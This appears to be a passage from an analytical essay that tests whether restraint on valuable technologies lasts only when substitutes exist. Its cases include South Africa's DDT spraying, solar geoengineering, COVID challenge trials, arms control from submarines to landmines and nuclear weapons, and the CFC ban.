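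However, the figures overstate the damage from giving up DDT. Cases tripled in 1996 mainly because heavy rain followed a drought, and mosquito resistance couldn't have made much difference by then. By the late 1990s the standard malaria drug was also failing in KwaZulu-Natal. A new drug arrived there early in 2001, so the later fall in cases wasn't all due to DDT. But in 2000, when the government had to decide about DDT, cases were still climbing and mosquitoes were surviving on treated walls.

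Farming is a useful comparison because it involves the same chemical in the same country. South African farmers had other ways to kill insects, and the country never brought back DDT for farming. It brought back only wall spraying, the use for which the substitute had failed. General public attitudes to DDT can't easily explain that difference. The sceptic can answer that spraying walls releases less DDT into the countryside than spraying fields, so people had less reason to object to it.

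International law makes the same distinction. The 2001 Stockholm Convention restricts DDT but lets countries use it against disease-carrying insects if they lack a safe, effective and affordable local alternative. This exemption may have helped the wider restraint last, because countries with malaria could join the treaty without giving up the use they needed most.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, at least a hundred times the direct costs. Cutting emissions fast enough would prevent the same damage, but Heninger expects that to cost much more. No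 government is known to have tried solar geoengineering at scale.

Much of the restraint on geoengineering came from scientists' own reluctance. Until 2006, even publishing papers on it was taboo, and only one or two appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an editor of a leading climate journal, broke the taboo with a paper, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Restraint on outdoor experiments lasted longer. Heninger counts two attempts to test stratospheric particles outdoors between 2010 and 2023. Neither went ahead, because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding hard to find, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment.

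In October 2010, 193 countries adopted a moratorium on the schemes at a biodiversity meeting, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2010) that opposes them. The moratorium isn't legally binding and exempts small scientific studies, so it can't explain why even small studies failed. Heninger thinks large countries hold back mainly because nobody has measured the risks outdoors. If so, opponents could stop a project worth trillions by blocking the cheap experiments that would measure those risks.

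The estimate that geoengineering is worth trillions is open to dispute. Heninger considers its risks much smaller than those of continued warming. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman 2025) describes a study by more than 40 experts who think geoengineering is extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences, such as winter warming in northern Eurasia. If they are right, the world gives up little by abstaining. Opponents have blocked the experiments that might settle the question, as AI Impacts complains in its summary of the case studies.

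The restraint has also loosened since Heninger wrote. Kaufman finds that some scientists are becoming more open to solar geoengineering as climate forecasts get worse. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced a £57 million programme that included small outdoor experiments, and later that year the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop particles for reflecting sunlight. Another start-up, Make Sunsets, has been releasing balloons with small amounts of sulphur dioxide since 2022. But Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida did the same in 2025.

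Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) calls the European Union's approach mixed. The EU has adopted a certification scheme for removing carbon dioxide from the air, another form of geoengineering, but in December 2024 its scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering. Carbon removal seems less frightening, but it is also easier to sell, because a company can measure the tonnes it removes and charge for them.

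### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people, give thousands of others a placebo, and wait to see who catches the disease. In a *human challenge trial*, they deliberately expose a much smaller number of volunteers, so they don't have to wait. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), also by Heninger, estimates that a challenge trial takes two months once preparations are complete. The ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines took four months.

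Restraint in research on people grew out of scandals. From the 1950s to the early 1970s researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook school in New York. In the Tuskegee study, doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis. Congress responded in 1974 with a law requiring ethics committees, known as institutional review boards, to approve research on people, and the boards still exist today.

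To estimate the losses from caution during the pandemic, Heninger spreads a total American loss of $10–22 trillion evenly over 25 months. On that basis, two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 deaths. When he instead compares deaths before and after vaccines became available, he gets only about 20,000. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study's estimate that challenge trials would have saved between one and eight months and between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The range in years of life comes entirely from the range in months, since the upper figure in each is eight times the lower.

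The time saved could have been close to zero. Before researchers can infect anyone, they have to grow the virus to medical standards, find a dose that causes only mild illness and prepare isolation units. Heninger writes that this usually takes at least 12 to 18 months but could take as few as eight. Yet he assumes everything would have been ready in July 2020. If the work had begun in March 2020 and taken eight months, it would have finished in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced that their vaccines worked. He also considers skipping the preparations and exposing volunteers directly to sick people, which could have given an answer by May. He calls that estimate very speculative, and this approach would have been far more dangerous.

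So ordinary trials were a better substitute than the trillion-dollar figures suggest. Genetic Literacy Project's *Human challenge trials* (2020) argued that, with almost 100,000 confirmed new cases a day worldwide, researchers could test vaccines without infecting anyone themselves. The article was replying to a British researcher who saw only a 50% chance that enough people in Britain would catch the virus for Oxford's trial to give a clear result. Experts therefore disagreed in June 2020 about how good the substitute was.

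Other diseases suggest that the quality of the substitute matters. Heninger notes that review boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for diseases such as malaria, typhoid and dengue. In 2016 American regulators licensed a cholera vaccine for travellers largely because it had protected volunteers who deliberately drank the bacteria. Too few American travellers catch cholera for an ordinary trial to be practical. But doctors can cure cholera easily, whereas in 2020 they had no reliable treatment for COVID. The boards may therefore have been responding to the danger to volunteers rather than to the lack of another method.

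AI Impacts is inconsistent about how strong this restraint is. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes challenge trials as regulated "into almost non-existence", but Heninger's case study stresses that they have been slowed rather than abandoned. Britain approved a COVID challenge study in February 2021, which Burrell's *First, Do Harm* calls exciting but controversial. The study examined how infection develops and didn't test a vaccine. In 2024 the vaccine coalition CEPI and the EU announced up to $57 million for work on new coronavirus vaccines that includes challenge trials. The pandemic therefore left the method more acceptable, even though the most urgent need for it had passed.

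### Could anyone have collected the value?

The standard reply to both counterexamples is AI Impacts' own main doubt, that little of the value was capturable.

In the case of geoengineering, the reply is convincing for cities and companies. Heninger points out that a coastal city can build levees instead, for the same price or less. The largest oil companies made $10–25 billion a year and could perhaps have afforded to cool the planet to protect their market, but they would have risked a backlash from customers and governments.

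Large countries are the best test of restraint because they could pay for geoengineering and would keep much of the benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on net, based on what such countries already spend on climate policy and expect to get from it. That is roughly 0.03% of the American economy, hardly enough to justify a dispute with China or India over the weather. But the figure is difficult to reconcile with his global total. If the world gained $1 trillion a year by mid-century, a country that suffered a tenth of the world's climate damage would gain at least $100 billion. Either the global estimate is too high or the estimate for large countries is far too low.

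Timing is a better defence of the claim. Most of the benefit lies decades ahead, and particles in the stratosphere would start to cool the planet within months or a few years, so a government that waits until 2035 loses only the benefits it would have had before then. On this view, governments have lost little by abstaining so far and will lose more as the planet warms. This can be tested, because it predicts that governments will become more willing to test and use geoengineering as heat damage grows, even if no company finds a way to charge for it. The funding for ARIA and Stardust is weak early evidence for that prediction. The investors who put $60 million into Stardust evidently also think that somebody will be able to collect part of the value.

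Heninger expresses less doubt about vaccines than AI Impacts' summary does. He thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more in profit if its vaccine had come two months earlier. That seems more plausible if one company had got ahead of its rival than if both had moved faster together.

But the companies couldn't decide alone. The people with the most to gain from a trial needed approval from review boards, which had almost nothing to gain. These boards have the same lopsided incentives as other regulators, and nobody can appeal against their decisions. A technology's total value, and even the share that companies can collect, will therefore predict little about whether restraint lasts unless the people who collect that value can also end the restraint.

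Governments were losing a great deal of output and tax revenue, and in principle they could have changed the rules. The American government instead funded Operation Warp Speed, which ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so that factories could start early. Heninger thinks this probably saved months. Manufacturing doses early was thus another partial substitute for challenge trials, and it didn't require infecting volunteers.

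That makes challenge trials a poor counterexample to the claim. Geoengineering is a stronger one, mainly because restraint stopped cheap research as well as expensive deployment. But geoengineering doesn't yet show that restraint can last once abstaining means giving up a great deal.

### Replaceable only in hindsight

Each of these defences is reasonable by itself, but together they show how easily the claim can become circular. It is circular to conclude that ordinary trials were good enough because restraint on challenge trials lasted, or that pyrethroids were a poor substitute because South Africa returned to DDT.

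Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog describes a related mistake. When a state passes up a promising technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology was never viable, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been. Because nobody built it, there are no customers or factories to point to as evidence against that assumption. Maas also mentions powered sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A historian who knew only that England kept sawing by hand might conclude that mechanical saws weren't worth having.

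The remedy is to judge a technology's value and substitutes by what people knew when restraint began. The next table gives rough judgments of this kind for five decisions. They can only illustrate the method, since the outcomes are well known.

| Decision | What people could have known at the time | What the claim would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new offshore leases, 1981 | Oil near a record price, and imports insecure | Short restraint | 27 years in law, over 40 in practice off California |
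| Halt to deepwater drilling, 2010 | Working rigs idle, and thousands of jobs at risk | Short restraint | Under five months |
| End of DDT house spraying, 1996 | Pyrethroids worked well and were affordable | Long restraint | About four years |
| Geoengineering moratorium, 2010 | Little benefit for decades | Long restraint | No known deployment at scale |
| No COVID challenge trials, 2020 | Experts disagreed about ordinary trials | Unclear | No challenge trial before the first vaccines |

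On this coding, two predictions succeed, two fail and one can't be scored. The failures are the 1981 leasing ban and DDT, both usually cited in support of the claim. In 1996 the substitute for DDT looked good, so a researcher would have wrongly predicted that South Africa's restraint would last.

A researcher who updated the coding every year would have made a better prediction. Scientists had found the resistant mosquitoes by the end of 1999, so a researcher who reassessed the substitute that December would have predicted trouble some months before DDT returned. Regular updates don't make the claim circular as long as researchers fix the dates in advance. If they reassess a substitute only after a government has repealed its ban, they will nearly always find that it was bad.

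To test this properly, one team could collect price lists, engineering reports and parliamentary debates from before each cut-off date and remove anything that hinted at later events. Two coders who didn't know the outcome would independently answer a few fixed questions. How much more would the best substitute cost? What share of demand could it meet within one year, and within five? How much would the people with power to end the restraint gain by doing so? Coders can't forget what happened to famous technologies, but the team could describe an insecticide as "product A" and leave out the country. If the two coders often disagreed, their answers would be too unreliable to use.

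A different team would record how long each restraint lasted, without seeing the codes. Some restraints are still in force. The one on California's coast, for example, should count as having lasted at least 42 years. Statisticians call such cases *censored* and have standard methods for including them. Leaving them out would remove the longest-lasting restraints and make restraint look less durable than it is.

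### The trouble with famous cases

Careful coding won't help if researchers start with the best-known cases. Suppose the sacrifice involved in abstaining has no effect on whether restraint lasts. Out of 100 restraints, 50 required a large sacrifice and 50 a small one, and half of each kind ended early. Historians write about 20 of the 25 large-sacrifice restraints that ended early, because a dramatic reversal makes a good story, but only five from each of the other three groups. In the histories, 80% of large-sacrifice restraints ended early (20 out of 25), compared with 50% of small-sacrifice ones (5 out of 10), so readers will wrongly conclude that restraint is less likely to last when the sacrifice is large.

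The bias can also run the other way. If writers look for people who resisted strong temptation, they might find 20 lasting restraints that required large sacrifices and five cases from each other group. In that sample, 80% of the restraints that required large sacrifices lasted, but only half of those that required small ones, so restraint seems more likely to last when people give up more. AI Impacts' search for resisted temptations risks this error. *Muddling Along* reports that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, but a search for long pauses would produce that result even if most pauses were short. *Muddling Along* also acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban or crippling regulation.

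Researchers could avoid much of this by starting from disasters instead of restraints. They might list every industrial accident since 1950 that killed at least 50 people, along with spills and drug scandals above some fixed size, and then look up what governments did after each one. Many probably did nothing, and those cases would help explain why restraints begin. To study how long restraints last, researchers would use every restraint on the list, including obscure ones such as a local ban on storing a chemical near houses. The obscure cases are tedious to research, but they would not have been selected for how they ended.

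## Does military value wear restraint down?

A country can replace a nuclear reactor with a gas plant regardless of what its neighbours build. But most of a weapon's value depends on what rivals have, so the disadvantage of going without one can suddenly grow if a rival starts to build it, and nobody can force the rival to stop. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make promises that outsiders can check, explains that states mostly enforce arms control through reciprocity, with each holding back as long as the others do.

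Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, describe two cases in which rulers restricted guns to keep political control. In 1523 Henry VIII of England barred people who earned less than £100 a year from owning guns, but when he went to war with France in 1543, he let every male aged 16 or over have one. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns effectively stopped gun production for about 250 years. Japan had weak neighbours and little fighting at home, so there were no battles in which guns would have helped. Neither restriction was a response to a disaster. But a historian can judge how exposed a country was to invasion without knowing how long its restriction lasted, which is not true of most measures of military value.

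### Horror against usefulness

Scharre and Lamberth think arms control succeeds when states want it and can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of political instability or an arms race. Limits work more easily when the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, armies can obey the rule in practice, each side can check that the others comply, and few countries have to agree.

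Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor in whether states want a limit. They draw on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found that states resist banning a weapon if it is their only means of achieving some goal. This applies the claim about substitutes to weapons, and some lasting bans fit it well. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently still allows lasers that dazzle them temporarily. Armies have also mostly kept to an 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body, even though police forces prefer such bullets because they stop people more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Scharre and Lamberth find this ban strange, but it makes more sense if ordinary bullets do nearly the same job in war.

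Their historical summary lists 44 attempts at arms control, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 25 | Weapons in Antarctica, blinding lasers |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived | 3 | Size of navies between the world wars |
| Successful, then collapsed | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
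| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

About 60% of the attempts with a known outcome succeeded, more than one would expect if military competition always defeated restraint. But the summary doesn't score each weapon's military value, so it can't show whether states abandoned limits on useful weapons sooner. Many of the successes concern things that few generals wanted, such as bases on the moon. The list also includes gas and landmines several times each and leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit.

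The three limits that collapsed are more informative, because they lasted for years between bitter rivals. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences, and in 1987 they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the first treaty because of missiles from North Korea and Iran. The second ended in 2019 after Russia had violated it, but Russia had complained since 2007 that the treaty let China build missiles that Russia could not. In both cases, countries outside the treaty made restraint riskier for those bound by it. These are the governments' own explanations, though, and a government that wants to leave a treaty can usually cite a threat.

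### Submarines and merchant ships

The rules limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships followed a disaster. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing more than 1,000 people, and in 1917 Germany dropped its remaining limits on attacking merchant ships. In treaties of 1930 and 1936, the naval powers agreed that a submarine must warn a merchant ship before attacking it and provide for the safety of the crew.

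This was the traditional law for surface warships, and submarines could hardly obey it. A submarine depends on hiding and has no room for rescued sailors. If it surfaces to give a warning, a merchant ship can ram it or shoot at it. Britain armed its merchant ships in both world wars, and by 1939 even unarmed ones could radio a submarine's position to the navy.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules. Within weeks, Germany allowed them to sink some ships without warning, including those sailing without lights near the British Isles. The United States had condemned such attacks as inhumane in 1915, but in December 1941 its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

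In peacetime, navies gave up nothing by obeying the rules, because there were no enemy merchant ships to sink. The years of compliance before 1939 are therefore weak evidence of how durable this restraint was. In war, obeying the rules meant giving up most of what a submarine could do against an enemy's trade, and restraint ended almost at once.

Scharre and Lamberth put more blame on the rule's wording. They think a complete ban on submarines might have worked because it would have been simple and easy to obey. Britain proposed one at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. Britain stood to gain from a ban because it had a huge surface fleet and depended on imported food, while weaker navies would have lost a cheap way to threaten it. Military value can therefore explain why states rejected a ban that might have worked, as well as why they broke the rule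 they adopted.

### Was poison gas useless or unthinkable?

Germany released 170 tons of chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, in the first successful large gas attack. The attack showed that gas was useful as well as horrific, and Britain used chlorine itself a few months later. By the end of the war, the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. In 1925 states agreed in Geneva to ban the use of chemical weapons, though many reserved the right to retaliate. All the main powers had large stocks when the Second World War began. Germany used gas to murder people in the Holocaust, but apart from Japan's attacks on China, the main powers hardly used it on the battlefield.

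Scharre and Lamberth argue that the main difference between the two world wars was that by 1939 governments knew gas wouldn't decide the outcome. Gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and did little harm to troops with protective equipment. If Scharre and Lamberth are right, gas was easy for governments to give up.

But gas had some military value. Scharre and Lamberth themselves point out that soldiers in gas masks see, breathe and aim worse, and that far more states would use chemical weapons if military value were all that mattered. Armies also kept firing gas shells for years after their enemies had masks.

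Fear of retaliation explains the difference between the two world wars better than low value alone. Suppose a surprise gas attack is worth 30 points to an army, but the gas war that follows harms each side by 5 points a month. If the fighting lasts another year, the army gains 30 points and loses 60. If it lasts only three more months, the army loses 15 and comes out ahead. By 1916 both sides were already using gas, so an army gave up nothing by using more, whereas in 1940 the first army to use it would have started a gas war by provoking retaliation.

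This suggests restraint should be weakest when an army faces immediate defeat or when its enemy can't retaliate in kind. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. Japan used it against China, which had none, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. Bashar al-Assad used it in Syria against people who had neither masks nor gas.

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas remained unacceptable for historical reasons rather than because it was useless. People have condemned many new weapons, including crossbows and firearms, and then got used to them. But states singled out gas shells in an 1899 declaration, before armies had fired them in battle, and came to regard not using gas as a mark of civilisation. Scharre and Lamberth likewise trace the ban partly to a much older aversion to poison.

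The war in the Pacific supports Price's argument that a taboo restrained the use of gas. American troops were attacking Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where gas would have been effective, and Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States. President Roosevelt had nonetheless promised in 1943 not to use gas first. But until May 1945 Germany could have retaliated in Europe. The military also considered using gas in an invasion of Japan, and the taboo, which had held for a few years, might not have survived if the invasion had taken place.

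City bombing shows that low military value isn't enough to make restraint last. Britain and Germany both tried at first to avoid bombing each other's cities. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin, and neither side could stop. The campaigns killed tens of thousands of civilians without breaking morale. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no gas" is a line both sides can recognise, whereas "only military targets" leaves room for accidents and arguments about how close to a city is too close.

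Expectations about bombing may also have mattered. Hugh Trenchard, a head of Britain's air force between the wars, had claimed that the effect of bombing on morale was 20 times its physical effect. He was wrong, but a military that believes such a claim will think it gives up a large advantage by not bombing.

Chemical weapons' low military value and the fear of retaliation explain most of their record on the battlefield. These factors explain less well why states also gave up the stockpiles that deterred others. Members of a 1993 treaty had destroyed 99% of their declared chemical weapons by 2022. The United States and Russia could give theirs up because their nuclear weapons also deter attacks. Most members have no nuclear weapons, so the taboo, along with the treaty's inspections, probably mattered more to them.

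### Russia's neighbours and the landmine ban

The landmine treaty allows a better comparison because more than 160 countries accepted the same ban and only a few later faced a much greater threat. Governments began signing it in Ottawa in December 1997. It forbids them to make, keep or use antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Since then, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

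Scharre and Lamberth suspected in 2022 that many governments that joined the mine ban treaty thought they were giving up weapons they didn't use. They noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked about leaving the treaty as early as 2014, and that countries near Russia might decide they needed mines to defend their borders. In 2025, five of those countries gave notice that they were withdrawing (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025).

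| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Not on Human Rights Watch's list of states seeking mines |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million mines, with production from 2028 |
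| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers |

The figures for Finland and Poland come from *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual report, as summarised in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports that Polish production could begin as early as the end of 2026. No country had left the treaty before.

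*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that all five countries cited the "security situation in our region". Poland, which had finished destroying its old stockpile in 2016, has given the most detailed reasons. In The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, deputy defence minister Paweł Zalewski calls mines one of the most important parts of the country's eastern defences and points out that Russia never accepted the ban. He says Poland will keep its mines in reserve and lay them only if there is a realistic threat of Russian aggression. So far, Poland has dropped its restraint on owning mines but still refrains from laying them.

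Some of the evidence for the military value of antipersonnel mines is doubtful. A senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, quoted in UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, said that Ukraine had greatly delayed the 2022 invasion with almost three million of these mines on its border. But Scharre and Lamberth cite a June 2022 Human Rights Watch report that found no credible information that Ukrainian forces had used them. Human Rights Watch later reported Ukrainian use around Izium, which is not on the border. The treaty allows anti-tank mines, but they are only a partial substitute because they don't stop soldiers on foot.

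Russia's neighbours left the mine ban treaty because war had become more likely, not because Russia had acquired a new weapon, since Russia had never joined the treaty. If mines would prevent 100 units of damage during an invasion, and the yearly chance of invasion rises from 0.1% to 2%, the extra damage a country can expect from going without them rises twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2 units a year, even though the mines are no more effective than before.

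The pattern of withdrawals fits this. The five countries that have left all border Russia or its ally Belarus. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 remaining members, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently. Norway and Lebanon fit less well. Norway has stayed despite bordering Russia, although that border is short and remote, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. But Scharre and Lamberth identified Russia's neighbours as likely to waver before any of them left, so this is one of the few cases in which someone used the idea to make a correct prediction.

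Ukraine had the most to lose from giving up antipersonnel mines, but it could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty in the same way, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing country is at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. Human Rights Watch considers that unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new antipersonnel mines. Ukraine still counts among the treaty's 162 members, so the membership figure makes restraint look stronger than it is. The withdrawal rule may also unintentionally give a government that expects a war a reason to leave before it starts.

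The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but has at times limited its use of mines. President Obama restricted them in 2014, President Trump relaxed the restrictions in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and the second Trump administration reversed them again in 2025. Party politics explains these changes better than military value, which can't have risen and fallen so closely with each election.

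Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, so it would be wrong to blame the toll on countries withdrawing from it.

### Nuclear weapons

Mechanize's founders chose nuclear weapons as their test. The first serious attempt to give them up came in June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. The authority would carry out inspections, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

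The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Relative value helps explain the deadlock. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop developing a bomb while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have made the United States give up its lead before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. But Stalin also had other reasons to keep foreign inspectors out, and his bomb project was well under way when Baruch presented the American plan.

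The great powers never adopted the restraint proposed in the Baruch Plan, so it couldn't erode. The plan's failure is evidence about why restraint doesn't begin, yet some people cite nuclear weapons to predict how long restraint on another technology would last.

Other kinds of nuclear restraint did begin, and they have lasted well. Around 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Nine have them now. North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. A 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea openly carried out nuclear explosions. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

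Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success to the difficulty of building a bomb, so not all of this is restraint, since a country that can't build one isn't holding back. The remaining cases are the many governments that started or considered a programme and then stopped. Mechanize's founders could say that those governments didn't really need the bomb, but that is the kind of circular answer Drago objects to.

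A less circular defence of the claim is that nuclear weapons are replaceable for some countries, even if they aren't for the United States or Russia. For West Germany, Japan and South Korea, the American promise to retaliate on their behalf was a substitute for their own weapons, and it existed before they decided whether to build any. This doesn't explain Britain and France, which had the same promise and built bombs anyway, partly because they doubted it and partly for prestige.

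Computer simulations are also a substitute for nuclear testing, at least for countries that have already tested many times. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992 and can use the data in its simulations. A country with little test data would give up more by not testing, which fits the fact that only North Korea has tested recently.

It is harder to explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Retaliation would probably make a first strike against another nuclear power worthless, but the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. Their leaders may have considered such an attack unacceptable, or may have thought ordinary bombs could destroy the same targets with much less political damage. A weapon can be extremely valuable to own even if firing it would be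 nearly useless, and owning, testing and using nuclear weapons each have different substitutes. It therefore makes little sense to assign a single value to what a country gives up by abstaining from them.

Some military technologies have also come back after decades. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that concerns about risk and treaty commitments led the United States to give up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and a space-based missile defence called Brilliant Pebbles. Since he wrote, Russia has announced a long test flight of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the United States has begun work on new interceptors in space. When the United States dropped its cruise missile in 1964, ballistic missiles could already reach the same targets. Russia now says it needs a missile that can evade American defences. If that is its real motive, ballistic missiles have become a less reliable substitute.

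The same could happen to American promises of protection. If restraint depends on having a substitute, allies with the skills to build a bomb, such as South Korea, Germany and Poland, should become more willing to build one if they come to doubt those promises. Those closest to a nuclear-armed rival should move first. If these countries went decades without either a bomb or a credible promise, norms or the Non-Proliferation Treaty would explain their restraint better than substitutes do.

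## Can restraint bring about its own substitutes?

A country that closes its reactors can burn gas instead because gas plants already exist. But even when no substitute exists, a ban creates customers for anything that can replace the banned product, so companies may develop a substitute that nobody would otherwise have paid for. A researcher who looked at such a case 20 years later might conclude that restraint lasted because a cheap substitute was available, without realizing that companies had developed it because of the continuing ban.

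The best evidence that restraint can bring about its own substitutes comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies first sold in 1928 as refrigerator coolants and later used in spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic, but they destroy the ozone layer. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (González and Zaelke, 2025) describes that layer as the only one of nine vital planetary systems that people have endangered and then set on course to recover.

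### From the warning to the ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could break down the stratospheric ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The first bans, in the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Scandinavia, covered only spray cans. They cost almost nothing, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, because manufacturers needed a chemical that behaved like a CFC.

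Chemists knew that a replacement had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine, because chlorine damages the ozone layer. Swapping one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 for hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and swapping both gives HFC-32. Chemists had been making molecules of this kind since the 1930s, but turning them into products took much more work (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). The table shows how far DuPont, which made about half of America's CFCs, and its rivals had got at each stage.

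| Date | Limits on CFCs | What DuPont and its rivals had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Bans on spray cans in a few countries | Cheap alternatives to CFC sprays | Replacements for most other uses |
| 1981 | None on other uses, after American industry blocked a proposed freeze | Candidate molecules and a few years of research | A market, since replacements would cost two to five times as much as CFCs |
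| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: a 50% cut by 1998 | The same candidates, with HCFC-22 already in large-scale production | Toxicity tests, production methods and suitable equipment for the most promising candidates |
| 1990–92 | Amendments agreed in London and Copenhagen: a complete ban | Many new patents on replacements | Replacements without environmental problems of their own |

Some manufacturers looked for replacements in the late 1970s, when wider regulation seemed likely. They stopped around 1981, when it no longer did, and resumed work on the same molecules after 1987, when there was again a prospect of selling them.

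### Did the treaty cause the research?

Dugoua tested this by searching American patents and a large collection of scientific journals for the names of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates for replacing CFCs. Few patents or papers mentioned any of the 14 before 1987, but many did afterwards.

Chemical research might have grown around 1990 anyway, so Dugoua compared the CFC replacements with chemicals regulated as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. These have similar industrial uses but no connection with the ozone treaty. She selected the 28 for which research had followed the most similar path before 1987, then subtracted the later growth in research on them from the growth in research on the replacements.

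On this comparison, the average replacement gained 21 extra patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over its previous average of 5.4. The number of papers rose by more than 500%.

These figures are probably too high, because more than a third of the patents mention several of the 14 molecules, and the method counts those patents once for each molecule. Dugoua's second method counts each document only once. It compares the 14 molecules as a group with a weighted average of other chemicals, with weights chosen to match the group's record up to 1985. This method gives an increase of 135% for patents and 177% for papers.

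The timing of patents suggests that companies did much of the work on substitutes after the treaty. A rival account holds that the industry already had them. Dugoua quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition" to safe alternatives. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them before their competitors did, and patenting should have jumped within months of the treaty. Instead it rose gradually, and the increase becomes statistically clear only in 1989. DuPont and another producer, Allied, probably had a head start, since they applied in the first weeks for some patents that later inventors cited heavily. But most of their highly cited patents date from 1989 to 1991.

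Governments could also have signed the treaty because they knew that replacements were on the way, but Dugoua points out that the outcome of the negotiations was uncertain until the last minute. Two events that helped the treaty had nothing to do with the state of research at DuPont. Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration and approved the agreement. Britain, the main European opponent, had given up the presidency of the European Community, which left countries keener on a treaty to lead for Europe.

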